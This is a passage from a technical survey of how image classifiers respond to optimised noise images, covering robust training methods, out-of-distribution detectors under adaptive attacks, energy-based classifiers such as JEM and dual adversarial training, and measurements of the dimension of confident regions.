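| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.832 | 0.620 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| JEM | 92.8% | 40.5% | 0.118 | 0.025 |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.999 | 0.998 |

RATIO matched the robust accuracy of adversarial training and kept ACET's resistance to noise. JEM, the energy-based model, had the worst results on noise, and Augustin and colleagues could not confirm the earlier claim that it assigns low confidence to nonsensical images. ACET had considerable robust accuracy even though it never trained on attacked real images. Augustin and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to ignore irrelevant patterns around unrelated images also ignores them around real ones.

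The attack on noise was limited to an L2 distance of 1, which allows an average change of only 0.018 per pixel value, so the result doesn't show what a search over all possible images would find. RATIO also has no provable bound.

In another test, Augustin and colleagues altered photographs of unrelated objects to raise the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, with L2 limits from 0.5 to 3. Visible features of the class appeared for both RATIO and the adversarially trained network. But the adversarially trained network was often highly confident before strong features appeared, while RATIO's confidence usually rose only afterwards. RATIO therefore seems to combine the two acceptable responses to a search, although this test started from photographs instead of noise.

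Training on equal numbers of real and unrelated images makes a classifier underconfident about real ones. To compare the classifiers fairly, Augustin and colleagues rescaled each one's logits so that its confidence matched its accuracy as closely as possible. They divided the logits of the RATIO network in the table by 0.43, which more than doubled the differences between them. Without this step, a 90% threshold would have made RATIO look more resistant than it was.

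ACET was also hard to train on photographs. A 20-step training attack was often too weak to find the most confident images, so the network gradually became less resistant. Even with up to 40 steps, a large CIFAR-10 network ended up with about 10% confidence on real test photographs. Augustin and colleagues had to use a smaller network for ACET, but RATIO trained reliably on the large one.

### Stronger guarantees

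Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, broke two published defences by adapting the attacks to them. They also addressed a weakness of CCU, whose mixtures are too simple to give guarantees for unrelated images that resemble the training data. Their classifier, ProoD, replaces the mixtures with a small second network, which estimates the probability s(x) that an image belongs to the task at all:

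p(y|x) = s(x) q(y|x) + (1 − s(x))/K.

The confidence cannot exceed s(x) + (1 − s(x))/K. With ten classes (K = 10), 90% confidence requires s(x) to be at least 8/9. If s(x) is at most 0.2 throughout a region, the confidence there is at most 28%.

Meinke and colleagues find such a limit using interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each unit in a network can take. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives an upper limit on s(x) that holds for every image within a chosen L∞ distance of an unrelated image. Training then lowers this limit directly.

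The ranges become too wide to be useful in deep networks. An earlier method that applied them to the entire classifier therefore needed a shallow network, which reached only 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. ProoD applies them only to the second network, so the main classifier can use any architecture, with almost no loss of accuracy. The guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of each unrelated image, so the classifier could still assign high confidence to a noise image elsewhere in the cube.

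### Detectors and adaptive attacks

Much recent work adds a separate detector to an existing classifier. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a detector, PRO, based on the observation that small changes to an image usually affect a classifier's confidence less when the image resembles the training data. PRO searches for a small change that lowers the confidence and uses the lowered confidence as its score. The paper recommends using PRO with adversarially trained classifiers.

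An attacker can try to make a detector treat an unfamiliar image as familiar or a familiar one as unfamiliar. *HALO* (2025) trains a classifier to resist both attacks. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) reports that leading detectors remain highly vulnerable and that PRO protects against only one of the two attacks. The paper's detector, ROSS, scores many noisy copies of an image and takes the median. If the median is high enough, ROSS raises it further when the scores vary little between copies. Under attack, its AUROC was up to 0.40 higher than that of earlier methods.

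Stability may be a poor way to detect distal adversarials. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images lie deep inside a class's region, where small random changes might barely affect the confidence, so ROSS could raise their scores for being stable. Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS on unfamiliar images from other datasets, such as house numbers, textures and places, so their results do not show how it would respond to optimised noise.

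*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) shows how much a detector's performance can depend on whether the attacker takes it into account. The paper's detector measures how stable a classifier's decision is under small changes. When the attacker ignored the detector, the stability score separated correct from incorrect answers on test photographs with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for ordinary confidence. When the attacker also optimized for stability, the attacked images became more stable than the originals, and the AUROC for detecting them fell to 0.09 with an L∞ limit of 4/255 and 0.05 with 8/255.

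However, only 6% and 9% of these attacks still changed the classifier's label, so avoiding detection greatly reduced their success rate. The reduction might be smaller for a search that starts from noise, because it doesn't have to overcome the evidence for a correct class or stay close to a photograph.

### Noise images from another model

An attacker can make noise images using one classifier and then try them on a different target classifier. *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) compares this kind of transfer with a direct search on the same models.

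A dense associative memory compares an image with a set of learned patterns (2,000 in this study) and raises each positive match to a power n. If a full match counts as 1, a half match counts as 0.25 when n = 2 but only about one billionth when n = 30. Many partial matches can therefore add up to a confident answer when n is low, and the model behaves much like an ordinary ReLU network. When n is high, the answer depends on a few close matches, and most of the learned patterns look like whole digits.

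Krotov and Hopfield trained four models on MNIST, with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30, all with test errors between 1.4% and 1.8%. They optimised 1,000 noise images on each model, 100 for each digit, and tested all four models on them. The images from the n = 2 model looked like speckled noise. That model classified them with an average confidence of 98.5%, and the n = 3 model also had very high confidence, but the n = 20 and n = 30 models had only about 10%.

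When Krotov and Hopfield ran the search directly on the high-power models, it reached high confidence, and the static turned into plausible handwritten digits. The models therefore pass the test in the second acceptable way. The transfer test could not have shown this, because the models could have withheld confidence from the transferred images even if the direct search had ended in confident static.

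The direct search was also fairly well suited to these models. Raising matches to a high power can make gradients extremely small far from the learned patterns, but each search step had a fixed length, so a small gradient alone would not have stopped the search. However, this was only one method, started from faint Gaussian noise, and another might find images that the models label with high confidence but that do not look like digits.

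Krotov and Hopfield suggest using a high-power model to screen images for a more accurate but more vulnerable classifier. This could stop noise images made on a conventional network. But an attacker with access to both models could optimise an image to fool both at once, and the transfer test does not measure how well the pair would resist that.

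## Energy-based classifiers

An energy-based model gives every possible input a number called its energy, and a lower energy means the model treats the input as more probable. In 2019, Grathwohl and colleagues showed that the logits of any classifier already define an energy, and they trained a classifier, JEM, to use it. When they optimised noise to raise JEM's confidence in "car", features of cars appeared in the images. But in another test in the same paper, JEM was more confident about raw noise than about photographs more than half the time.

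### From logits to a density

An energy function E(x) defines a probability density

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images, which makes the total probability 1. Nobody can compute Z for images with 3,072 values. However, it is the same for every image, so it cancels when one image is compared with another. If the energy of one image is lower by 1, the model treats that image as about 2.7 times as probable.

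JEM begins with the joint density of an image and a label. If z_y(x) is the logit for class y, then

p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z,

so the energy of the pair is −z_y(x). Adding up the joint density over all classes gives the density of the image alone:

p(x) = Σ_k exp(z_k(x)) / Z.

The energy of the image is therefore

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k(x)).

If one logit is well above the others, this is close to minus the largest logit. Dividing the joint density by the density of the image gives

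p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x) = exp(z_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(z_k(x)).

The unknown Z cancels, leaving the ordinary softmax, so JEM computes its confidence the same way as other softmax classifiers.

The photograph with logits of 9, 5 and 2 and the static image with logits of −1, −5 and −8 from the earlier example both get 98.1% confidence for "cat", but their energies are −9.02 and 0.98. If the classifier is interpreted as an energy-based model, the photograph is about 22,000 times as probable as the static. This ratio means little for an ordinary classifier, because training does not control the overall level of the logits. JEM adds a second training objective that controls this level.

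### How JEM learns the density

The logarithm of the joint density has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

Maximising the first part is the same as minimising the usual cross-entropy loss. The second part is harder, because Z changes whenever the weights change. Its gradient with respect to the weights θ is

∇_θ log p(x) = (average of ∇_θ E(x′) over images x′ drawn from the model) − ∇_θ E(x).

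Following this gradient lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model itself considers probable. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled images x and compute the cross-entropy loss.
2. Take starting images x′ from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, replacing 5% of them with fresh uniform noise.
3. Change each x′ in 20 steps, using x′ ← x′ − α∇E(x′) + σ · (Gaussian noise), with α = 1 and σ = 0.01.
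4. Update the weights to reduce −log p(y|x) + E(x) − E(x′), and put x′ in the buffer.

The third step is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Like the search for distal adversarials, it starts from noise and follows a gradient, but it lowers the energy instead of raising the confidence in one class.

Suppose that, partway through training, JEM gives photographs an energy of about −9 and a pattern of static an energy of −15. The sampling steps move downhill in energy, so some samples are likely to end near that static. The weight update then raises the static's energy. This continues until the samples and the photographs have similar energies, ideally when the samples look like photographs. Ordinary training has no step that raises the energy of sampled images, so static can still have very high logits afterward.

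The method has two limitations for distal adversarials. It can correct only the low-energy noise that the sampler reaches, and it penalises noise for having low energy, regardless of how confidently the classifier labels it.

JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard Wide ResNet. Most of the difference came from removing batch normalisation, which makes a network's output for one image depend on the rest of the batch during training. Removing it from the standard network lowered accuracy to 93.6%. Changing the training objective had a much larger effect. When Grathwohl and colleagues split the joint density into log p(x|y) and log p(y) instead, JEM's accuracy dropped to 30.1%.

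JEM's generated images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 38.4, where lower is better. SNGAN, a dedicated image generator of the time, scored 25.5.

### Why training often failed

Grathwohl and colleagues report that their models regularly diverged during training, which means the loss grew uncontrollably. Occasionally the buffer supplied a sample with an even higher energy than fresh noise. The gradient for that image was orders of magnitude larger than for the others and ruined the weights. They could not prevent this by limiting the size of the gradients or energies without making the classifier or its images worse. Usually they restarted from a saved copy of the model with a different random seed. This worked less well late in training, so they raised the number of sampling steps from 20 to 40.

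Each sampling step takes about as much computation as one training update of an ordinary classifier, so JEM's 20 steps make training many times slower. Starting every sample from fresh noise was more stable, but it needed at least 80 steps, and even then the models eventually diverged.

In theory, SGLD with JEM's step size requires random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 at every step, which would swamp an image whose pixel values run from −1 to 1. JEM uses 0.01 instead, so its samples also don't follow the model's density exactly. The buffer is also the likely reason the longest runs almost always ended in cars. New samples almost always looked like frogs, so the model had linked an image's content to the sample's age.

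### The comparison of three classifiers

In their noise test, Grathwohl and colleagues maximised p(car|x) on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and showed images that had passed 0.9.

| Classifier | Images labelled "car" with more than 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Unstructured noise |
| Adversarially trained, L2 limit of 0.5 | "Somewhat structured", but unrealistic |
| JEM | Visible car attributes and properties of natural images |

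The adversarially trained network came from Santurkar and colleagues. Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that JEM "does not confidently classify nonsensical images".

The evidence for this conclusion is one figure with one target class. Grathwohl and colleagues give no success rate, so the figure could show nearly every search or only those that worked. If most searches on JEM stalled below 90% confidence, that would count in JEM's favour, but it would be a different finding from the one in the figure. They also did not ask people to rate the images or to guess the class without being told it. Readers know the target was "car", which makes a vague resemblance easier to see.

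The classifiers differed in architecture as well as training. JEM was a Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, while the adversarially trained network was a standard ResNet. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of learning a density, though there is a large difference between the baseline's images, which look like static, and JEM's, which show car features.

### JEM on raw noise

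The appendix reports an AUROC of 0.41 for JEM's confidence on uniform noise, against 0.97 for the baseline. JEM's result is worse than chance, because it gives a random noise image more confidence than a random photograph about 59% of the time. The appendix also tests other images and other scores, including JEM's density, which separates uniform noise from photographs perfectly.

| Images compared with CIFAR-10 | JEM's confidence | JEM's density | Steepness of the density |
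|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant images | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

JEM can assign an image a low density but a high confidence, because the density depends on the level of the logits and the confidence depends on the differences between them. Suppose that JEM gives a photograph of a car a logit of 5 for "car" and −3 for each of the nine other classes. Its confidence is 99.7% and the energy is about −5. If a noise image has a logit of −20 for "frog" and −30 for every other class, its energy is about 20, so JEM assigns it a density roughly 70 billion times lower than the photograph's. The confidence is still 99.96%, because the logit for "frog" is 10 higher than the others.

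JEM's training allows this outcome. The cross-entropy loss covers only labelled photographs, and the density term requires only that the logits for noise all be low, not that they be equal. Two other models in the appendix, which learn a density for each class, showed the same pattern. Their densities separated uniform noise from photographs perfectly, but the AUROCs of their confidence were 0.05 and 0.0.

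The result on raw noise is also compatible with the car images. The AUROC uses the confidence in whichever class scores highest, whereas the search raised the confidence in "car" only. If JEM labelled a raw noise image "frog" with 99% confidence, that image would lower the AUROC, but the search would have to keep changing it until "car" scored highest, and car features could appear in the process.

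Together, the two results contradict the general claim that JEM is not confident about nonsense, because JEM typically classifies uniform noise with at least as much confidence as a photograph. The figure supports the narrower claim that the images shown had some features of cars by the time JEM's confidence in "car" passed 90%.

Augustin and colleagues measured an even lower AUROC for JEM's confidence on uniform noise, 0.118, and do not explain the difference from 0.41. Across six kinds of unfamiliar images, JEM's mean confidence was 69.7%, compared with 62.0% for their baseline. When they altered photographs of unrelated objects, JEM, like the adversarially trained network, became overconfident before strong features of the predicted class were visible. When they altered CIFAR-10 photographs in the same way, some class features appeared, but with many artefacts.

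An engineer could use JEM's density to reject noise before looking at the classifier's confidence. An offset like the one in ABS would have a similar effect. With η = 0.001, confidence in the example above would fall from 99.96% to 10% for the noise image and hardly change for the car photograph. The offset did not help ordinary networks, and whether it would work on JEM depends on the density JEM assigns to optimised noise. Grathwohl and colleagues do not report the density of their car images.

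The density could not distinguish photographs from constant images, in which every value is the same, and it was worse than confidence at detecting unfamiliar photographs. One reason is that an image can have a high density even though a sampler would almost never produce it, because the density drops sharply all around it. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore tried the steepness of the density as a score, treating an image as more normal if log p(x) changes slowly around it. This score did better on most of the image sets, but no score was best on all of them.

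### Robustness to small changes

Grathwohl and colleagues also found JEM considerably more robust than the baseline to small changes in real photographs. Its robustness improved further when they ran one or ten sampling steps on each image before classifying it. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which uses JEMs to study how closely classifiers match human perception, explains that sampling steps tend to move any input towards a region to which the model assigns higher probability. This may return an attacked photograph to its correct class.

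Later tests without refinement were less favourable. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, measured a robust accuracy of only 6.11% for the released JEM under a 20-step attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Adversarially trained networks are far more robust, even though many of them generate worse images than JEM. A classifier's optimised images can therefore have recognisable features even when small changes to its inputs easily fool it.

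### Adversarial training in terms of energy

Adversarial training never asks a network to learn a density, yet the resulting networks can generate pictures. Zhu and colleagues explain this by rewriting the cross-entropy loss as a difference between two energies:

L(x, y) = −log p(y|x) = E(x, y) − E(x).

Here E(x, y) = −z_y(x) is the energy of the image together with its label, and E(x) is the energy of the image alone. An attack raises the loss, mostly by raising E(x, y), and the weight update then lowers E(x, y) for the attacked image. Zhu and colleagues measured both effects throughout 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. E(x) rose after some updates and fell after others.

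Repeating these two steps around every training image should leave E(x, y) low and flat near real photographs. To check this, Zhu and colleagues plotted the energy around one CIFAR-10 photograph. For an ordinary network, the energy changed steeply and was lowest some distance from the photograph, so a search that lowered the energy would tend to move away from realistic images. For an adversarially trained network, the energy around the photograph was lower and smoother.

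JEM and adversarial training reach similar results. JEM's training starts far from the data and raises the energy of low-energy samples it finds, while adversarial training starts at the data and lowers the energy of high-energy images it finds nearby. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) develops this connection into a single probabilistic framework for adversarial training and for generating images from the trained network.

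If this explanation is correct, an attack should not be necessary, because random changes also produce some images with higher energy. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training ordinary classifiers on photographs with added Gaussian noise and then generating images from them. At a noise level of 8/255, objects in the generated images were hard to recognise. At 16/255, the shape of a ship was visible, and at 24/255, cars, birds and ships were recognisable, though the image quality was poor. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on clean photographs. Random noise needs to be stronger than an attack because most random directions raise the energy only slightly.

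In this experiment, recognisable features appeared in images from networks that had neither a density objective nor adversarial training, so the car features in the JEM figure do not alone show that JEM's density is responsible for them.

The two energies also describe the search for distal adversarials. The direction that raises the confidence in class y is

∇ log p(y|x) = −∇E(x, y) + ∇E(x).

The first term makes the image more probable as a member of class y, and the second makes it less probable as an image of any kind. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the second term adds noise unrelated to the class, and leaving it out gave them better pictures of ships from an adversarially trained network. A search that follows the class logit may therefore produce more realistic images than one that follows the confidence, even on the same classifier.

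Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, found that attacks on real images change E(x) in opposite directions depending on their goal. An untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label, lowers E(x), so by this measure the attacked image is more normal than the original. A targeted attack, which aims for a chosen wrong class, raises E(x). For example, if an untargeted attack changes the logits of a photograph from 9, 5 and 2 to 3, 14 and 2, where the first class is correct, E(x, y) for that class rises from −9 to −3, but E(x) falls from about −9 to −14 because the largest logit is now higher.

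The usual search for distal adversarials is a targeted attack that starts from noise. If it behaves like targeted attacks on photographs, it will not raise the density the model assigns to the noise very much, and a density score could still detect the resulting image. An attacker who knew about the score could maximize the target class's logit instead, which also raises the density.

Mirza and colleagues found that, among robust classifiers, the more robust ones had a smaller difference between the energies of original and attacked images. They also found that robust overfitting, in which a network's resistance to attacks on new images declines late in adversarial training, occurred when the energies of original and attacked images suddenly moved far apart.

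### Bringing the energies together

Researchers have since tried to combine JEM's image generation with the robustness of adversarial training. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that most improved versions of JEM keep the sampling loop, while one replaces it with a separately trained generator. Almost all have been tested only on images. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) still describes JEM's image quality as worse than that of dedicated generators.

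Zhu and colleagues made an early attempt with Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT), which attacks E(x, y) directly and also trains the density. On CIFAR-10, it raised JEM's robust accuracy from 6.11% to 30.55% and left the FID almost unchanged at 38.24. But accuracy on clean photographs fell from 92.9% to 85.16%.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first compared how much a 20-step attack changes E(x, y) in different CIFAR-10 classifiers. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. SADA-JEM is a 2023 version of JEM with a smoother energy. The last row is the paper's own method, EB-JDAT.

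| Classifier | Mean energy difference | Accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 42.46% |
| Adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 66.12% |

The classifiers with smaller differences were more accurate under attack. This follows partly from the definition of E(x, y) as minus the logit of the correct class, since an attack that barely lowers that logit is less likely to change the label.

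Jiang and colleagues also compared real photographs with generated ones. Their energies overlapped more for JEMs than for adversarially trained networks. EB-JDAT therefore tries to align the energies of real, attacked and generated images by modelling all of them at once:

log p(x, x̃, y) = log p(y|x̃, x) + log p(x̃|x) + log p(x),

where x̃ is an attacked version of x. The first term trains the classifier on attacked images. For the second, the method searches for an altered image with a high energy that still looks similar to the original, and then updates the weights to reduce the difference in energy. The third term is JEM's density objective, which still relies on SGLD.

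EB-JDAT reached a robust accuracy of 64.76% on CIFAR-10 and 35.63% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues report that these figures were 9.24 and 4.86 percentage points higher than those of the best adversarial training methods they compared, and that EB-JDAT's accuracy and image quality stayed close to those of the leading JEMs.

### Dual adversarial training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, removed the SGLD sampler altogether. Their method, dual adversarial training (DAT), uses adversarial training for the labels and a second attack for the energy. The second attack takes an unrelated image, picks a class at random and raises the logit of that class in up to 40 or 50 steps on CIFAR-10. Each step has a fixed length, but there is no limit on the total change. The network then learns to distinguish the results x′ from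 real images x by minimising

−log s(−E(x)) − log(1 − s(−E(x′))),

where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the negative energy into a number between 0 and 1.

This loss helps prevent the runaway gradients that made JEM diverge. It multiplies the gradient of each generated image's energy by s(−E(x′)), which is 0.993 for an energy of −5 and 0.007 for an energy of 5. The loss therefore almost stops raising an image's energy once it is high, whereas JEM's loss pushes equally hard at every energy.

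The table gives results on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack and an L2 limit of 0.5, so the figures are not comparable with those for EB-JDAT.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| SADA-JEM | 95.5% | 31.9% | 9.4 |
| Adversarial training | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.4 |
| RATIO | 92.2% | 76.3% | 22.0 |
| DAT, 40 steps | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.1 |
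| DAT, 50 steps | 90.7% | 74.7% | 7.6 |

DAT kept the robust accuracy of adversarial training and generated much better images. More attack steps improved the images further but made the classifier slightly worse. SADA-JEM was less robust than JEM in this test, although it was far more robust in the test by Jiang and colleagues, whose 20-step attack may have been too weak to find its failures.

DAT also works on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, a resolution that earlier energy-based classifiers had not reached. The largest network had 75.8% accuracy, 56.4% robust accuracy with an L2 limit of 3, and an FID of 3.29. Some dedicated generators have a better FID, as low as 1.73. When Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with L∞ attacks instead of L2, the FID was still low, at 4.11, but the images looked grainy and had scattered bright pixels.

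Yin and colleagues trained models with DAT five times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and none of the runs diverged. On CIFAR-10, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.09 percentage points. The whole procedure took between 1.05 and 1.56 times as much computation as adversarial training alone.

### DAT and noise

Yin and colleagues also trained DAT on CIFAR-10 with attacks that started from uniform noise instead of unrelated images. They used up to 105 steps and made each step larger, because noise is further from photographs than unrelated images are. The network reached 92.1% accuracy and 75.0% robust accuracy, with an FID of 12.0. It generated recognisable images of all ten classes from uniform noise, and the paper shows random examples.

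In some ways this is better evidence than the JEM figure, which covers only cars. But the search raised the class logit, while the test for distal adversarials raises the confidence, which could produce a different image. The paper also doesn't give the confidence of the generated images.

DAT resembles JEM on raw noise. Its energy separated uniform noise from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.9995. The AUROC was still 0.998 after an attack that could change the noise by an L2 distance of up to 1 (the limit was 3 for ImageNet noise). The AUROC for DAT's confidence was lower and depended heavily on the dataset.

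| Training data | Adversarial training, raw noise | DAT, raw noise | Adversarial training, optimised noise | DAT, optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.850 | 0.892 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.786 | 0.402 | 0.505 | 0.228 |
| ImageNet | 0.868 | 0.690 | 0.838 | 0.627 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, adding the energy objective made confidence less useful for telling noise from real images, even though it made the generated images much better. Yin and colleagues' analysis of the ideal solution suggests why. With a perfect attack and unlimited data, a real image would have an energy of exactly 0, and any other image an energy of 0 or more. For images far from the data, this only requires Σ_k exp(z_k) to be at most 1. It doesn't limit the differences between logits, so a noise image with a logit of −20 for one class and −30 for the rest would meet the condition and still get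 almost 100% confidence.

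## Measuring how much of image space a classifier labels with confidence

Tests on noise usually produce an image and a confidence score. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues generated very large numbers of optimised noise images and measured how widely they spread through the space of all possible images. They argue that the images an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" fill so much of this space that every other image lies close to one of them, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

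### The confident region and its dimension

A classifier's confident region for a class c is the set of all valid images that it assigns to c with a confidence above a threshold p₀:

R = {x in [0, 1]^D : p(c|x) > p₀}.

Salvatore and colleagues call this set the network's "perceptual manifold" for the class. They could not list all its members, so they sampled it by gradient ascent from uniform noise. They measured its dimension in two ways, using up to a million samples for each estimate.

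The participation ratio uses the covariance matrix of the samples, which records how the pixel values vary together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ_1 to λ_D, are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions. The ratio is

(λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²).

If samples in three dimensions have variances of 5, 5 and 0, the ratio is 100/50 = 2. With variances of 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance. If all D variances are equal, the ratio is D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. If the ratio is 10, the ten directions with the largest variances typically account for 70–80% of the total variance.

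The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses only the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, dividing the larger by the smaller. If the samples fill a d-dimensional surface, the chance that this ratio exceeds a value μ is μ^(−d). The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of samples in two dimensions, but for only about one in a million in 20 dimensions. Fitting this formula to the measured ratios gives d. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the method gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets.

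### Ordinary networks and CLIP

The table compares confident regions with real images of the same classes. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network is a Wide ResNet.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, confident region | Participation ratio, real images | Two-nearest-neighbour, confident region | Two-nearest-neighbour, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 | At least 500 | About 20 |
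| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | At least 412 | 21 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 | Not measured | Not measured |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 | At least 3,450 | About 45 |

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people do. They call this "exponential misalignment".

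CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so its confident region contains every image with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a chosen text. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers that CLIP produces for the image and the text. For full-size images, the texts included "a photo of a bedroom" and, as a control, a string of random letters. The optimised images looked like noise for both texts, and the dimensions of the two confident regions were statistically indistinguishable.

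No photograph corresponds to the random letters, so the high dimension can't come from the variety of things the text describes. CLIP turns any string into a target direction, and gradient ascent on noise apparently reaches nonsensical targets as easily as meaningful ones.

### More robust networks

Salvatore and colleagues then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional confident regions by both measures. The paper plots this correlation but gives no coefficient. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 on average across classes, and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate was about 150. Both are still far above the values for real images. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

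The ratio also varied between classes of the same network. The next table describes samples from four of the networks.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Noise |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable dog and horse |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable horse, dog and deer |

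Optimised images were recognisable only for the most robust networks, and only in the classes whose high-confidence regions had the lowest dimension. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy resists many small adversarial changes to photographs, but its optimised images were unrecognisable in all ten classes. On ImageNet, samples from lower-dimensional regions contained textures and parts of objects.

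The distance the search travelled followed the same pattern. The squared distance from the starting noise to the final image was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24.5, roughly as far as uniform noise is from a typical photograph. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs, with "truck" as the target class, and found slightly shorter distances than from noise. Networks whose regions were far from noise also tended to have regions far from photographs.

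### The ellipsoid model

To explain why dimension should affect distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the confident region with a filled ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions. They place its centre at random in the image cube and derive the expected squared distance from a random image:

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the remaining distance to the ellipsoid's edge in the other d directions, where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The paper draws these radii evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3.

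With d = 20 and D = 3,072, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. The second term is zero, because √(20/6) is only 1.8. With d = 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. For comparison, the expected squared distance between two random images is 512.

For the full-dimensional ellipsoid, the paper's simulation gives an expected squared distance of about 50, whereas the formula gives 11. The formula gives too low a value because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere with radius R. A point with coordinates y_i, measured from the centre along the axes, lies outside an ellipsoid with radii r_i if the sum of (y_i/r_i)² exceeds 1. A coordinate along an axis with radius 6 has 25 times as much weight in this sum as one along an axis with radius 30, so the short axes put a typical point much further outside the ellipsoid. Finding the nearest point on an ellipsoid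 with these unequal radii gives an expected squared distance of about 52, which agrees with the simulation.

The result also depends heavily on the chosen radii. If every radius were 1, the formula would give 509 for d = 20 and 468 for d = 3,072, so full dimension alone would bring the ellipsoid only slightly closer. The paper chose its radii to match an estimate of the volume of an ordinary network's region. But a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30 has about 10^275 times the volume of the image cube, so almost all of it lies outside the range of valid images. The model shows that a wide, high-dimensional set is close to everything, but it does not establish how wide a real network's region is.

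### Every confident region has full dimension

Several calculations that are not in the paper help to test the step from a high participation ratio to a large region.

Suppose a classifier gives an image 95% confidence in "cat". Its confidence is a continuous function of the pixel values, so all images within some small distance also get more than 90%. These images form a ball that extends in all 3,072 directions, so the confident region has dimension 3,072. The argument applies to any classifier, however robust, that has a continuous output and at least one such image. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* that the images to which a smooth model gives exactly the same confidence form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, provided the gradient is nonzero at all of them.

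Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after a faint change to any of the pixels, so the set of images that people confidently call cats also has full dimension. Salvatore and colleagues compare the network's region with a collection of photographs, which is only a small part of that set.

The participation ratio measures how evenly a set of samples spreads over the available directions. If photographs of a class have a ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in each pixel value, adding independent static with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the set vary in every direction but raises the ratio only to about 13. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate is more sensitive to such static because it depends on small differences between neighbouring samples.

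### How much of the spread comes from the starting noise

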